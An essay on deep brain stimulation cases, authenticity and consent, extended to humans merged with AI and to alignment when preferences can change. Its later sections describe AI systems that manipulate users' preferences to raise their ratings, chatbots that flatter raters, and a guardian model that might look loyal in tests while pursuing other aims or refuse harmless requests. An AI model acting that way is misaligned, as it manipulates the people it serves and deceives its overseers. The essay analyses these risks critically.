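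Kraemer's suggestion is still useful as a possibility because it separates feeling like oneself from being competent to consent, which people tend to confuse. Someone could feel most like himself in a state in which no doctor would accept his consent.

Another problem is that people tend to identify a person's true self with whatever they themselves consider good, according to research by Newman and colleagues that Pugh cites. If a patient becomes religious after surgery, his devout sister may think the change reveals his true self, while his atheist brother may attribute it to the electrodes. A developer who told an AI to serve people's true selves would in practice be telling it to serve somebody's idea of a good person.

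Some philosophers, such as David DeGrazia, hold that people have no hidden essence but create themselves, and that a change is authentic if the person autonomously chose it. Pugh and his colleagues combine the ideas of essence and self-creation. They think some traits are more or less fixed, but people can choose which of them to develop. On their view, even a radical change can be authentic if enough stable values remain for the person's choices to make sense. This is more plausible than a fixed essence, but it makes authenticity depend largely on whether the choice was autonomous.

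### A coherent life story

Marya Schechtman thinks people's identity consists in the stories by which they make sense of their lives. In her theory, a person must be able to explain why they tell their story as they do, and the story must fit the basic facts about people and the world. Schechtman argues that changes caused by stimulation can make a story fail both conditions. If an electric current makes a man generous, he may have no explanation to give, and if he describes it as a gradual change of heart, his story is false.

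Françoise Baylis replies that agreeing to brain surgery is itself an explanation. She also objects that illness, accidents and much else in life interrupt people's stories too. If every interruption threatens identity, then it is trivially true that stimulation does.

Mr. B. meets Schechtman's conditions quite well. He said "it seems as if Johnny Cash goes together with DBS", so his story included the device, and he described feeling like the hero of a film when he listened to Cash. *Losing Meaning* (Leuenberger, 2021) points out that a coherent story can still lose meaning. If Mr. B. loves a song because the singer's voice moves him, the song means something to him. If he comes to think he loves it because a current reaches his nucleus accumbens, this explanation may be equally true, but it doesn't tell him why the song matters.

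Leuenberger's example of such a loss is Sam, a patient of the psychiatrist Peter Kramer. After taking the antidepressant Prozac, Sam lost some of his rough edges and his interest in pornographic videos. He had defended these traits for years, but now they seemed to him part of an illness. Mr. B. doesn't seem to have suffered a similar loss.

In *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, Glannon (2009) thinks the Dutch patient probably had enough continuity to benefit from his own decision, because he could still remember what it was like to be unable to move and feel the relief of moving again. The doubt arises because sudden mania could disrupt his life so badly that he seemed to become a different person, and it would then be unclear who benefited from the treatment.

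Talk of stimulation creating a different person is rarely literal. Pugh explains that, on Derek Parfit's theory, someone remains the same person through overlapping chains of psychological links such as memories, intentions and beliefs. A chain is strong enough if the number of links that hold over any day is at least half the number that hold over a day in the life of nearly every actual person. Stimulation is very unlikely to break enough links to fall below that threshold.

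Glannon's conclusion is reasonable, but it sets a low standard for value preservation. A woman whose implant turned her from a pacifist into a supporter of war would also remember having been a pacifist. As de Haan's team objected, people can fit the same change into more than one coherent story.

### Responding to reasons

Another test is whether the person can still respond to reasons. Autonomous people can understand their situation, weigh what matters to them and change course when they learn something important. For example, a letter from the bank about unpaid debts is normally a good reason to stop spending. The Dutch patient's doctors reported that he lost the insight to act on such reasons while manic and regained it when they changed the settings. His decision off stimulation therefore has more authority than any he made while manic. This test gives the clearest answer in his case,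 and that answer matches what his doctors did.

Glannon finds it paradoxical that the man used his autonomy, in this sense, to choose a treatment that would immediately remove it, including his ability to change his mind. Someone who writes instructions for a future with dementia also makes a decision for their later self, but dementia comes on slowly and can't be undone. The Dutch patient's doctors could restore his judgment by turning off the stimulator, so Glannon thinks they should have offered to do this from time to time and ask him again. They would have had to respect his refusal of these reviews if he was competent when he made it.

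Glannon sees no obvious sign that the misery of lying in bed distorted the man's decision, and adds that mild depression doesn't by itself make someone unable to decide. People also differ in what they can bear. Glannon contrasts the patient with Sigmund Freud, who had painful oral cancer for years but took nothing stronger than aspirin until near the end of his life because he preferred to think clearly.

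Glannon goes further and says that for this patient, how life felt mattered more than his broader values and commitments. The patient's choice alone doesn't show that, because being able to walk to the window or feed himself may have been central to his idea of a dignified life.

Kraemer and Glannon can both be right, because Kraemer asks which state felt like the patient's own and Glannon asks in which state the patient was able to decide. The answers could differ, and Glannon's question was more useful for the practical problem the doctors faced.

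Mr. B.'s case poses no difficulty here. Nobody needs a reason to prefer one singer to another, and he could presumably have turned the music off if a neighbour had asked for quiet. He felt no anxiety before listening and no discomfort if something stopped him, and Mantione and colleagues use these facts to argue that his listening wasn't a new compulsion.

The weakness of this approach is that people weigh reasons by their values. Someone whose values have changed can listen carefully, argue well and reach conclusions they would once have found appalling. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues, 2025) mentions a woman with severe Tourette's syndrome, a disorder that causes involuntary movements and sounds. After stimulation her symptoms were much milder and she preferred her more "normal"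 self, but her family worried about changes in her political and religious views.

Her new views on politics and God may have been reasonable. A woman who can go out without attracting stares will meet more people, and may rethink what she believes. The stimulation may instead have changed what she cared about, in which case a test of her reasoning might have found nothing wrong. Shaw and colleagues take the case from a commentary on a single patient, so it is very weak evidence.

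### When a change in personality matters

Pugh distinguishes between stimulation that makes people act against their values and stimulation that changes the values themselves, a distinction that makes sense of most of these cases. A woman who gambles and is ashamed of it is acting against her values. She may lose her savings, but she can still judge whether the treatment is worth the risk. If she stops seeing anything wrong with losing the savings, stimulation has changed the values she uses to judge the treatment. Pugh considers this more serious if the new values are inauthentic. He doesn't think every change of values is a loss of autonomy, since people also change their values for good reasons.

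The hypersexual man had the first problem. Mr. B. had neither problem, unless his new taste in music counts as a change in values. The Dutch patient's mania impaired his ability to understand and use information, so he couldn't make decisions about his treatment, whatever his values were. Of the four, only the woman with Tourette's syndrome may have had a lasting change in her values.

Some of de Haan's patients disliked a new trait and still thought it was truly theirs, so whether patients like a change doesn't settle whether it matters. Leentjens, who had reported the Dutch case, gives patients' experience a larger role in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (2017), written with Horstkötter and de Wert. They note that divorce or the death of a spouse also forces people to revise their idea of who they are. They conclude that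 such changes aren't wrong in themselves, and that the important question is whether patients find them disruptive or liberating.

This rule is humane in a clinic, where the doctor wants the patient to do well and has no interest in making them easier to please, but it is a poor one for a merged AI, which might also change whether people found the result liberating.

Pugh also points out that medical ethics gives little guidance on what to do if a patient makes one decision with stimulation on and a conflicting one with it off. The Dutch doctors didn't have to solve this problem because their patient was competent in only one of the two states. A person merged with an AI might be lucid and well informed whether the link was on or off, but want to keep it in one state and remove it in the other.

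### Means, goals and principles

Richter asks which kinds of decision a person can safely hand over to a device. He distinguishes three levels of autonomy, which he adapts from the philosopher Christoph Hubig.

| Level | What it involves | Example | Can a device take it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Choosing the means to a fixed goal | A speech implant picks the likeliest next letter | Almost entirely, within limits |
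| Strategic | Choosing or ranking goals within a wider plan | A self-driving car decides on a detour | Partly, if people can step in |
| Moral | Accepting a principle as one's own reason for acting | Someone keeps a promise because they think they should | No |

He proposes that handing operational or strategic decisions to the device is acceptable if it preserves or increases the patient's autonomy. For strategic decisions, the patient must also be able to understand, assess, challenge and interrupt what it does.

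One of his examples is Cora, a fictional woman with depression invented by Schönau and colleagues. Her adaptive stimulator raises her mood whenever her brain activity suggests that she needs it. At a funeral she should feel sad, but the device can detect only her brain activity, so it makes strategic decisions about her life without information about what is happening in it. Asking Cora before each adjustment would help, but Richter notes that this becomes impractical if the device has to adjust itself several times a day.

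The levels are a helpful guide to what a merged AI should be allowed to decide, but they are less helpful for detecting changes in values, because a device can leave every decision to the person and still change how the person decides. The Dutch patient's simple stimulator chose neither means nor goals, yet it affected his conduct more than a sophisticated speech implant affects its user's.

Richter accepts that people whose personality has changed radically still act intentionally, and he imagines a patient who treats everyone badly and feels authentic doing it. Richter would not force this patient to give up the implant, even if the patient had asked beforehand for it to be removed in such a case. This is uncomfortable for a merger with AI, because if the link made someone value the link, and they remained competent, their earlier wish to be rid of it would not justify removing it against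 their will.

### Systems that change what they are supposed to satisfy

AI researchers have also studied this problem. Most alignment methods treat people's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, each action the system takes can change both the world and the person's "cognitive state", which includes everything that affects how the person evaluates things. A person can then rate the same action well in one state and badly in another.

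In one example, Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one anyway, he rates that −100, but he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each later one +100. A system that adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step breaks even after two steps and is ahead after three. If it plans at least three steps ahead, its best strategy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob ends up delighted with the system, which nobody programmed to manipulate him.

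A merged AI could do this far more directly. Imagine Tom, a retired teacher who spends most of his week looking after his grandchildren. His AI is little help with small children, but it can give him as many good chess problems as he wants. Suppose it also has write access to his brain and could make chess feel much more rewarding and time with the children much less so. The table shows how Tom would rate a life centred on his grandchildren and a life centred on chess, each out of ten, by his present values and by the values he would have after the change.

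| | Tom stays as he is | Tom changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rated by his old values | 8 | 3 |
| Rated by his new values | 4 | 9 |

Whether the AI should change him depends on how its designers tell it to use these numbers.

- If it judges by Tom's old values, it compares 8 with 3 and leaves him alone.
- If it judges by how satisfied he is at the time, it compares the 8 he would give his life now with the 9 he would give it after the change. It changes him.
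- If it acts only when both sets of values agree, it leaves him alone, because his old values object.

Averaging the scores from Tom's old and new values doesn't settle the choice, because staying the same scores (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 and changing also scores (3 + 9) / 2 = 6. If the designers give his old values a weight *w* and his new ones 1 − *w*, staying the same scores 4 + 4*w* and changing scores 9 − 6*w*. Tom is then safe from being changed only if *w* is greater than one half, and the designers can't work out what *w* should be from the scores.

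Judging by satisfaction at the time has another fault. Comparing 9 with 8 assumes a point means the same to both versions of Tom, but a happier person may simply give higher marks. If the AI lifted Tom's mood so that he rated everything two points higher, his present life would score 10 and the system would count as a success without improving anything. The other two rules don't have this problem, because they only compare ratings made with the same set of values.

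How far ahead the system plans also matters. Suppose that Tom keeps his old values for the first month of the change and rates it 3, then rates every later month 9. After *n* months, the change totals 3 + 9(*n* − 1) = 9*n* − 6 points, compared with 8*n* for leaving him alone. The change has the higher total once *n* is greater than 6, and after ten months it has 84 points to 80. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of cases in which the change is permanent. In those cases, a system that maximises satisfaction at the time will bring about the change if people would be more satisfied on average after it and the system plans far enough ahead.

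An AI that planned only a month or two ahead would leave Tom alone, but Carroll and colleagues show that short planning has its own dangers. A video site that is optimized only for the next click will offer clickbait, even though viewers trust the site less afterwards.

All of this could happen without the AI having hostile aims. During training, the system might try many small adjustments to Tom's brain, and its developers' software would reinforce those followed by better ratings. Mr. B.'s case gives some reason to think that such adjustments could exist. He acquired a strong pleasure that was easy to satisfy and didn't wear off for years. This happened by accident, and his stimulator couldn't detect it. An AI rewarded for its user's satisfaction would have a reason to look for effects like this.

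Something milder may already happen with chatbots, which can earn better ratings by flattering the people who rate them. Carroll and colleagues liken training on people's ratings of finished answers to judging by the values people end up with.

### Can old values have the last word?

One remedy is to judge everything by the values people had before the system could influence them, which protects Tom and would have protected Bob. But if Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when he got the system, the system would keep him one and pull him back if he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Their other example is Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he believes in unhealthy patterns of thinking and then encourages those patterns.

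Following people's old values can even lead to a change that makes them miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to become a poet, though he wouldn't be happy as one. An AI that followed this ambition would urge him to write. He would become a poet and hate it, and the AI would endlessly encourage him to continue.

Requiring old and new values to agree is safer. Carroll and colleagues call a policy "unambiguously desirable" if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of values they might hold. Mr. B.'s treatment probably meets this standard, since both versions of him would surely care more about relief from severe illness than about any difference in musical taste.

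The Dutch patient's choice might pass too. He preferred mobility with mania when he was off stimulation, and he very likely would have preferred it once manic. His inability to manage his own affairs while stimulated may therefore be more troubling than any conflict between his preferences, since it would remain even if his two selves agreed completely.

His case also shows that value preservation is ambiguous. It allows a merged person to act on new values if they would have accepted them beforehand. The Dutch patient accepted a life with mania without necessarily accepting the values he would act on when manic. A person might similarly agree to a merger in order to walk or earn a living, and put up with the new desires it brought. That should count as consent to the device, but it doesn't preserve the person's values, which alignment depends on.

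The main drawback of requiring agreement is that it can rule out almost every policy. In several of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy that passes is doing nothing. They compare eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change, and find that each either encourages undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be of much use.

One of the eight is an appealing compromise in which the system would judge by the values people would have developed without it, leaving room for them to grow up or change their minds. For Tom this means asking what he would have wanted in five years' time if he had never had the link. Nobody can observe this, though comparing him with similar people who had no link might give a rough idea. The rule also gives up any chance of the AI helping people develop better values than they would have reached alone.

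### Why education and medicine seem different

Advocates of merger can reply that people change one another's values all the time, often for the better. A boy who cares only about football may leave school caring about poetry as well, though he didn't ask for this and at 12 might have disliked the idea. Carroll and colleagues note that tutoring software and therapy chatbots are meant largely to influence their users. If value preservation ruled out any change that the earlier person would have disliked, it would rule out a good deal of education and some successful psychotherapy.

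This is a strong reply, and it means a change in values can't be objectionable just because it is a change. Carroll and colleagues make the same point formally. They keep the mathematics of Bob's example but change the story, and the influence can then seem desirable. The ratings alone don't show whether a change is legitimate, so one has to look at how it came about.

Leuenberger separates direct from indirect influence. A teacher or a therapist influences a person indirectly, through the person's own thinking, and the person can disagree. A drug or an electrode changes the brain directly, bypassing that thinking. She adds that changes are harder to make sense of when they happen fast, when their cause is plainly biological and when the patient plays little part in them.

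Whether an influence acts directly on the brain makes some difference, but it can't be the whole answer. Many people are glad to have antidepressants, which act directly, and Bob's AI corrupted him just by giving him things to read.

Consent is also a poor test of whether a change in someone's preferences is legitimate. School legitimately shapes children's preferences without their consent. Mr. B. consented to surgery, but nobody could have warned him that stimulation would make him like Johnny Cash's music.

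It matters more whether people can resist the influence while it is going on, as a student can by arguing with a teacher. Leentjens and colleagues point out that patients can stop taking their pills or ignore a therapist's advice, but that they depend largely on a doctor to adjust a stimulator. Richter's requirement that people can understand, challenge and interrupt a device is meant to let them resist its influence.

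The reason for the change matters too. A good music teacher often leaves pupils harder to please, because they start to hear mistakes they used to miss, yet the teacher would do it again. An AI trained to maximise satisfaction has the opposite incentive, and would tend to move people towards wanting whatever it can most easily supply. One test of an influence is therefore whether it would still have happened if it had made the person harder to satisfy. Bob's and Tom's conversions fail this test. Ordinary deep brain stimulation passes, because the device is not optimised for the patient's opinion of it. Schools and clinics can also fail, for example if their income depends on satisfaction surveys.

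Newer alignment work also examines why preferences change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that developers need to understand why people's moral judgments shift before deciding how an AI should respond. The AI should take account of the change if people's later answers reflect better-formed preferences, but it may be right to ignore it if they have stopped considering all the information in front of them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring how AI systems affect the formation of preferences over time and limiting the kinds of influence they may have. These aims are sensible, but someone still has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

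A merged AI with write access and a reward for its user's satisfaction would do badly by all of these standards. It could change people without going through their judgment, they would find it hard to notice or resist, and it would be rewarded for making them easy to please. Advocates could design it not to learn from any rating that its own stimulation might have affected, and require it to use only words to change someone's mind. That would keep much of what is good about education. It would also give up some of what makes merger attractive, since the AI might have to ignore nearly everything a person felt while connected.

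## Who decides what a brain device does?

Restrictions on a merged AI would work only if somebody built them into the device and nobody later removed them. A merged person's behavior would therefore depend partly on whoever set the link's goals and limits. Deep brain stimulation raises a simpler version of the same issue, because a doctor, a patient and a company each control part of the device.

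### Who sets the stimulator

The clinician chooses the settings. The patient may have a remote control, which Leuenberger notes can turn the device on and off and adjust it. The clinician usually decides how far the patient can adjust it, and may allow changes within a narrow range or none. The manufacturer limits what both of them can do, because it designs the hardware, writes the software and sets the maximum output. It can also stop supporting the device.

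*Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) describes how one large American centre divides control of the stimulator between Parkinson's patients and the clinical team. Patients can switch it on and off, for example before a medical procedure or in an emergency, and the team controls the rest. Experts recommend constant stimulation because the symptoms are constant, so few patients would use the switch to protest against a setting. Patients influence the settings mainly by telling the team how they feel.

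This works well while the patient, the neurologist and the manufacturer share an aim, such as relieving stiffness. They are more likely to disagree about stimulation that feels good.

### When stimulation feels good

Russell Portenoy and colleagues (1986), in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, described a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus to treat severe chronic pain. She could start the stimulation and change its strength herself. According to Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, she found that it also gave her erotic pleasure, especially near full power.

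Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report on what followed. At her worst, the patient stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and hygiene. She tampered with the device to increase the current, and developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. Over two years she also had frequent anxiety attacks and became almost completely inactive.

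At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, and each time she soon demanded it back. The limit seems to be what she wanted on reflection, but someone who simply did as she asked would have had to take the device away and then return it.

Portenoy and his colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. Mind Hacks mentions a similar report from 2005, but few such cases have appeared. Their rarity is only mildly reassuring, because most patients have never had a control that would make this addiction possible.

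Heavy use of a brain device doesn't prove that people like the stimulation. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a 1963 report on two patients who could stimulate reward areas of their own brains, found that people will often stimulate themselves for reasons other than pleasure. An AI that inferred its user's goals from how often they pressed a button could make the same mistake as the video site that measured enjoyment by minutes watched.

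A person can also control when a device stimulates their brain without controlling what the stimulation does. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* describes another 1963 experiment, by Robert Heath's group at Tulane University. A 35-year-old man had electrodes in eight parts of his brain, and the researchers had labelled each one rewarding or aversive. He could press a lever or a button, but the researchers decided which electrode each control activated, and kept changing it.

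A 33-year-old German man made a much more modest request. He had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, and he went to a hospital in Tübingen to have the battery replaced. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate his feelings from 1 to 10. The magazine Nautilus published his answers.

| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
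|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They settled on 3 volts, at which the man felt roughly normal. The next day he asked Synofzik to raise the voltage because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, saying that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people need room for their moods to rise and fall. The man gave in and went home. He soon stopped coming to check-ups, and the doctors lost track of him.

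In a 2012 article about the case, Synofzik and two colleagues argued that doctors needn't exceed established therapeutic levels just because a patient wants them to, since patients don't set their own pacemakers either. Nautilus objects that few people understand heart rhythms, but everyone is an expert on their own mood. This is a fair objection to the comparison, because the man knew how he felt and recognised that 5 volts was too much. But he had tried 4 volts only briefly, so neither he nor Synofzik could know what several weeks of it would do to his sleep, work or judgment.

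The three researchers did not think it was necessarily unethical to use stimulation to make people happier. They objected because nobody had shown that it would benefit those people, and because the system and the operation cost at least $70,000. Better evidence and cheaper devices could therefore overturn their refusal, and someone would then have to decide how much happiness is enough.

Other patients have probably had experiences like the Tübingen patient's. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, an earlier paper from de Haan's interviews with 18 patients, reports that seven had spells of hypomania after a change of settings, usually an increase in voltage. The spells lasted about two days. Most of these patients enjoyed them and wished they had lasted longer, though two found their high spirits a bit too much.

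### How much control patients want

In a study by Merner and colleagues, people with Parkinson's disease wanted less control over their stimulators after surgery than before it, although the researchers had expected them to want more. The team recruited 52 patients and interviewed them before surgery and three and six months after. At each interview, patients rated from 0 to 10 how much control they wanted over the settings and how much control they felt they had over their lives. Their ratings of control over their lives rose after surgery.

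Patients whose sense of control over their lives grew more tended to have a larger drop in their wish to control the device. The correlation was weak (−0.31), so one change accounts for only about 10 percent of the variation in the other.

The reasons patients gave changed too. Among the 39 patients with complete interviews, the share who gave reasons for wanting no control beyond the on-off switch rose from 54 percent before surgery to 77 percent six months after, while the share who gave reasons for wanting the main say fell from 49 to 31 percent. Some gave both kinds of reason. Many said they trusted the team, and some were afraid of hurting themselves or breaking the stimulator.

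Part of the fall may be due to a change in what patients meant by control. Before surgery, several said the on-off switch gave them no control at all, but by the end of the study they felt it gave them the main control. None of them could adjust the settings, so they were judging that ability without having used it.

Klein and colleagues (2016) asked 15 people who had stimulators for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder about a future device they could control with their brain signals. Merner and colleagues report that most would not have been comfortable with sole or main control and preferred to leave the settings to the clinical team. *Using brain-computer interfaces*, a review of interview and survey studies, adds that some expected such a device to help them express themselves, while others feared it would distort their sense of self. Participants also saw a risk that other people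 would hold the device responsible for the participants' actions.

Together the two studies suggest that many patients are happy to let others choose the settings and don't feel that they lose control of their lives by doing so. But the people choosing were people the patients could talk to, and they had little to gain from a particular setting, so this is better evidence for trusting a good neurologist than for trusting a company's AI. Someone merged with an AI might also come to want less control because the link had made them more compliant, and a rating from 0 to 10 wouldn't show whether that was the reason.

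### Choosing a target for adaptive stimulation

With adaptive stimulation, neither the patient nor the doctor sets the stimulation from moment to moment, so more depends on what somebody decided in advance. Lu and Miao (2026) describe the repeating cycle in *Closed-loop neuromodulation*. The device records a signal, and software uses it to estimate the state of the brain. The software compares this estimate with a desired state, applies a rule to work out how the stimulation should change, and adjusts the output.

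A simple rule of this kind is:

new current = old current + *k* × (signal − target)

The current also has a minimum and a maximum. Suppose the signal is 14, the target is 10 and *k* is 0.05 milliamps per unit. The device raises the current by 0.05 × 4, or 0.2 milliamps. If the target were 12, the device would raise the current by only 0.1 milliamps. People have to choose the signal, the target, *k* and the two limits, or write software that chooses them, and the device can then calculate everything else.

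The table compares adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease with a design that doctors have tried for depression. The amygdala is a structure involved in fear and other emotions. Gamma activity is a faster rhythm than beta.

| Step | Parkinson's disease | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Beta activity in the subthalamic nucleus | Gamma activity in the amygdala |
| Target | A range between two limits | A threshold set for the individual |
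| Rule | Adjust the current when beta activity leaves the range | Stimulate when gamma activity crosses the threshold |
| Output | Pulses to the subthalamic nucleus | Pulses to the internal capsule and ventral striatum |
| Evidence | Several groups of patients | One patient |

Tremor is a fairly easy case because everyone can see the shaking and nearly everyone agrees that less of it is better, but patients have other concerns too. Haag, Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*, mention a man with tremor who chose not to activate his adaptive system because he worried about frequent operations to replace the battery. Doctors who aimed only to minimize his shaking would have chosen wrongly for him.

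Mood has no obvious target level, since the right level depends on events the device can't detect, as with Cora at the funeral. Specialists also disagree about what they are correcting in depression. Helen Mayberg, who helped pioneer deep brain stimulation for the condition, told Nautilus that she relieves patients of psychic pain, taking them from minus 10 to 0, and that the rest is up to them. She expects that stimulating the brain's reward system would make patients demand more and more current. Thomas Schlaepfer, a psychiatrist in Bonn, regards the inability to feel pleasure as the central symptom and stimulates the reward system. He said his team had never seen hypomania in patients they stimulated in the medial forebrain bundle. Adaptive devices built on these two theories would have different targets and might treat the same patient differently.

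A mood questionnaire score is not enough to decide what a brain device should do. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a patient whose examiners switched on one more electrode contact during a test. He immediately felt ecstatic, paced about the room and grabbed an examiner by the leg. His score on a questionnaire where lower means a better mood fell from 51 to −4, then rose to 46 when the examiners restored his usual settings. A device programmed to minimise that score would have kept him ecstatic. He rated his excitement at only 5 out of 10, so that rating gave little warning either.

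In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57 percent of the researchers interviewed raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One researcher thought patients would see a tremor as a malfunction, but would see their mood, anxiety and energy as much closer to the core of who they are.

Adaptive control also changes the patient's role. *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* points out that with constant stimulation the feedback comes from the patient's own assessment, whereas an adaptive device uses sensor readings. This could protect a patient like the woman with the thalamic electrode, because with an adaptive device she couldn't have got more current just by wanting it. But a patient who disliked the effect could change it only by switching the device off or asking the clinic to change the target.

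Clinical researchers have published little about who decides what a brain device does. Haag and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of adaptive devices in people, and only one had a dedicated discussion of ethics. None explicitly discussed self-determination or evaluated effects on identity, and many didn't describe how their algorithms worked.

Medical papers rarely have ethics sections, so their absence here is less alarming than it sounds. Of the 66 studies the review lists, 38 concerned epilepsy, where patients and doctors agree that they want fewer seizures, and only one concerned depression. The missing algorithms are a more serious fault, because without them an outsider can't tell what the device was meant to achieve. That will matter much more when developers apply the same methods to mood.

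### AI that does part of the work

Some BCIs already use AI to work out what the user is trying to do and help them do it, which engineers call shared autonomy. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes two versions. In goal selection, the system infers which object the user wants and carries out the whole movement. In predictive shared control, the system combines the user's signals with a model's predictions to plan and carry out the movement.

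Jonathan Kao's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, built such a "copilot" for a BCI that reads brain activity from outside the skull. It infers what the user intends and helps to move a cursor or a robotic arm, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). The abstract of the laboratory's paper, quoted in Special Education Today, reports that with the copilot a participant with paralysis hit targets with the cursor at 3.9 times the previous rate and used the arm to move blocks, which had been impossible without the AI.

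The participant wanted to move the blocks and now could, so it would be unreasonable to call this a loss of control. But the copilot helps by adding information that doesn't come from the user's brain at that moment, and which can outweigh the user's signal.

In a hypothetical example, a woman has tea on 80 percent of mornings and water on the rest. Today she wants water, but her brain signal is noisy and only 1.5 times as likely to occur when she wants water as when she wants tea. The copilot starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of tea. The signal lowers them to 4 / 1.5, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a 73 percent chance of tea, so the arm brings tea. If the signal had been clear enough to be nine times as likely when she wanted water, the odds of tea would have been 4 to 9 and the arm would have brought water.

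The copilot would still be right more often than one that ignored her habits, and she could send the tea back. But it would make most of its mistakes on mornings when she wanted something unusual. People trying to change their habits, such as by drinking less, would have this problem more often than people content with theirs. Better read access would help, because with a clearer signal the copilot could give more weight to what the user wants now. Adding write access wouldn't have this benefit, and it might make her want the tea.

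Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies*, want AI agents to become active partners of brain-computer interface users instead of only processing their signals. They consider the objection that users would have to keep checking the agent's work for plausible-looking mistakes, which is tiring and slow. They reply that agents could state how confident they are and ask the user when a signal is ambiguous.

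This is good advice, but answering questions also takes bandwidth. Chen and colleagues report that 15 to 30 percent of users can't achieve reliable control of a BCI even after extensive training. These users need the most help from an AI and are the least able to correct it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that as a BCI's sensors wear out, the AI may fill in the missing signals to keep the device working well. At some point it would be making up the user's intentions.

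### Who wrote the reply?

Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, has ALS and can't speak. In 2025 he was using his implant with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, to draft replies on Musk's social network X. In *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*, Tangermann quotes him as saying, "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft."

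Smith told Fox 29, in *3rd Neuralink brain implant patient able to communicate despite non-verbal ALS*, that the hardest thing about ALS was thinking faster than he could type. So he and Neuralink's team made an AI chat application that listens to the conversation and suggests replies, which it can speak in an AI copy of his old voice.

Casey Harrell, who also has ALS, uses an implant differently. He wrote *Living life through a brain-computer interface* with the researcher Nicholas Card, composing his parts by trying to speak and to move a cursor while four electrode arrays recorded activity in his motor cortex. Software used the recordings to identify the words he had chosen.

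English text carries about one bit of information per letter, so a typed reply of 60 letters carries about 60 bits from the person. Choosing one of four suggested replies carries two bits. The conversation goes faster because the AI supplies the other 58. Musk hopes a faster link will let people keep a real part in what AI does, but with suggested replies, some of the speed comes from the person doing less.

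Smith can reasonably claim the replies as his own. He understands the suggestions, can reject them all, and can still type something himself. People are likewise responsible for the letters they sign, even when an assistant drafted them. But Smith can be responsible for a reply that doesn't express what he would have said. If he wanted to disagree with a friend and all four suggestions were friendly, he might pick the least friendly one to keep the conversation moving, and his answer would be a little more agreeable than he intended. Over thousands of conversations, the AI's tendencies could affect how his friends see him.

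Neuralink's 2026 demonstration left more to the AI. A participant called up Grok by thought and gave it a task of their choice, and an agent of this kind works out at least some of the steps. *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability* (2016) argued that BCIs can strengthen people's autonomy by restoring speech and movement, while devices that act partly by themselves make it harder to say who is accountable. Smith's own answer is probably right for a single reply, but it becomes less convincing as the AI does more between the user's decisions and as the user has less chance to see what it did.

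### A duty of loyalty

Smith's implant, his chatbot and the network he posts on all come from Musk's companies. Nothing suggests that Grok slants his replies in their favour, but he would find it hard to tell if it did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want the law to forbid such slanting. They propose that a BCI whose AI interprets brain signals should owe its user fiduciary duties, like those of a doctor or lawyer. It would have to put the user's interests first, act with care and keep their brain data confidential.

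Under the proposal, a second AI, a "guardian model", would help enforce the duties by checking each action the first one proposed and blocking any that broke the rules. Experts in ethics, medicine and law would train the guardian by rating its decisions in simulated cases. In the example of a robotic arm for a paralysed person, the system might detect the brain activity that comes before a conscious decision to reach for something. It could prepare to move, but would have to wait for the decision before moving. Outside reviewers would watch for gradual changes in how the system interpreted its user, and a separate trust might hold the brain data so that the company couldn't exploit them.

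The proposal deals well with conflicts of interest. A BCI company could earn money by selling access to its users' attention or by making the device hard to give up, and a legal duty would let users sue if it did. The duty would also cover influence that users can't detect. The law imposes such duties on doctors and lawyers mainly because patients and clients can't detect such influence either.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge the guardian's weaknesses. Developers set the limits within which it works, and could loosen them under financial pressure. The guardian might learn to look loyal during tests while pursuing something else, or it might become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. It is also an AI that has to pursue what people want, so its designers face the alignment problem again. This version of the problem may be easier, since blocking bad actions is a narrower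 job than choosing good ones.

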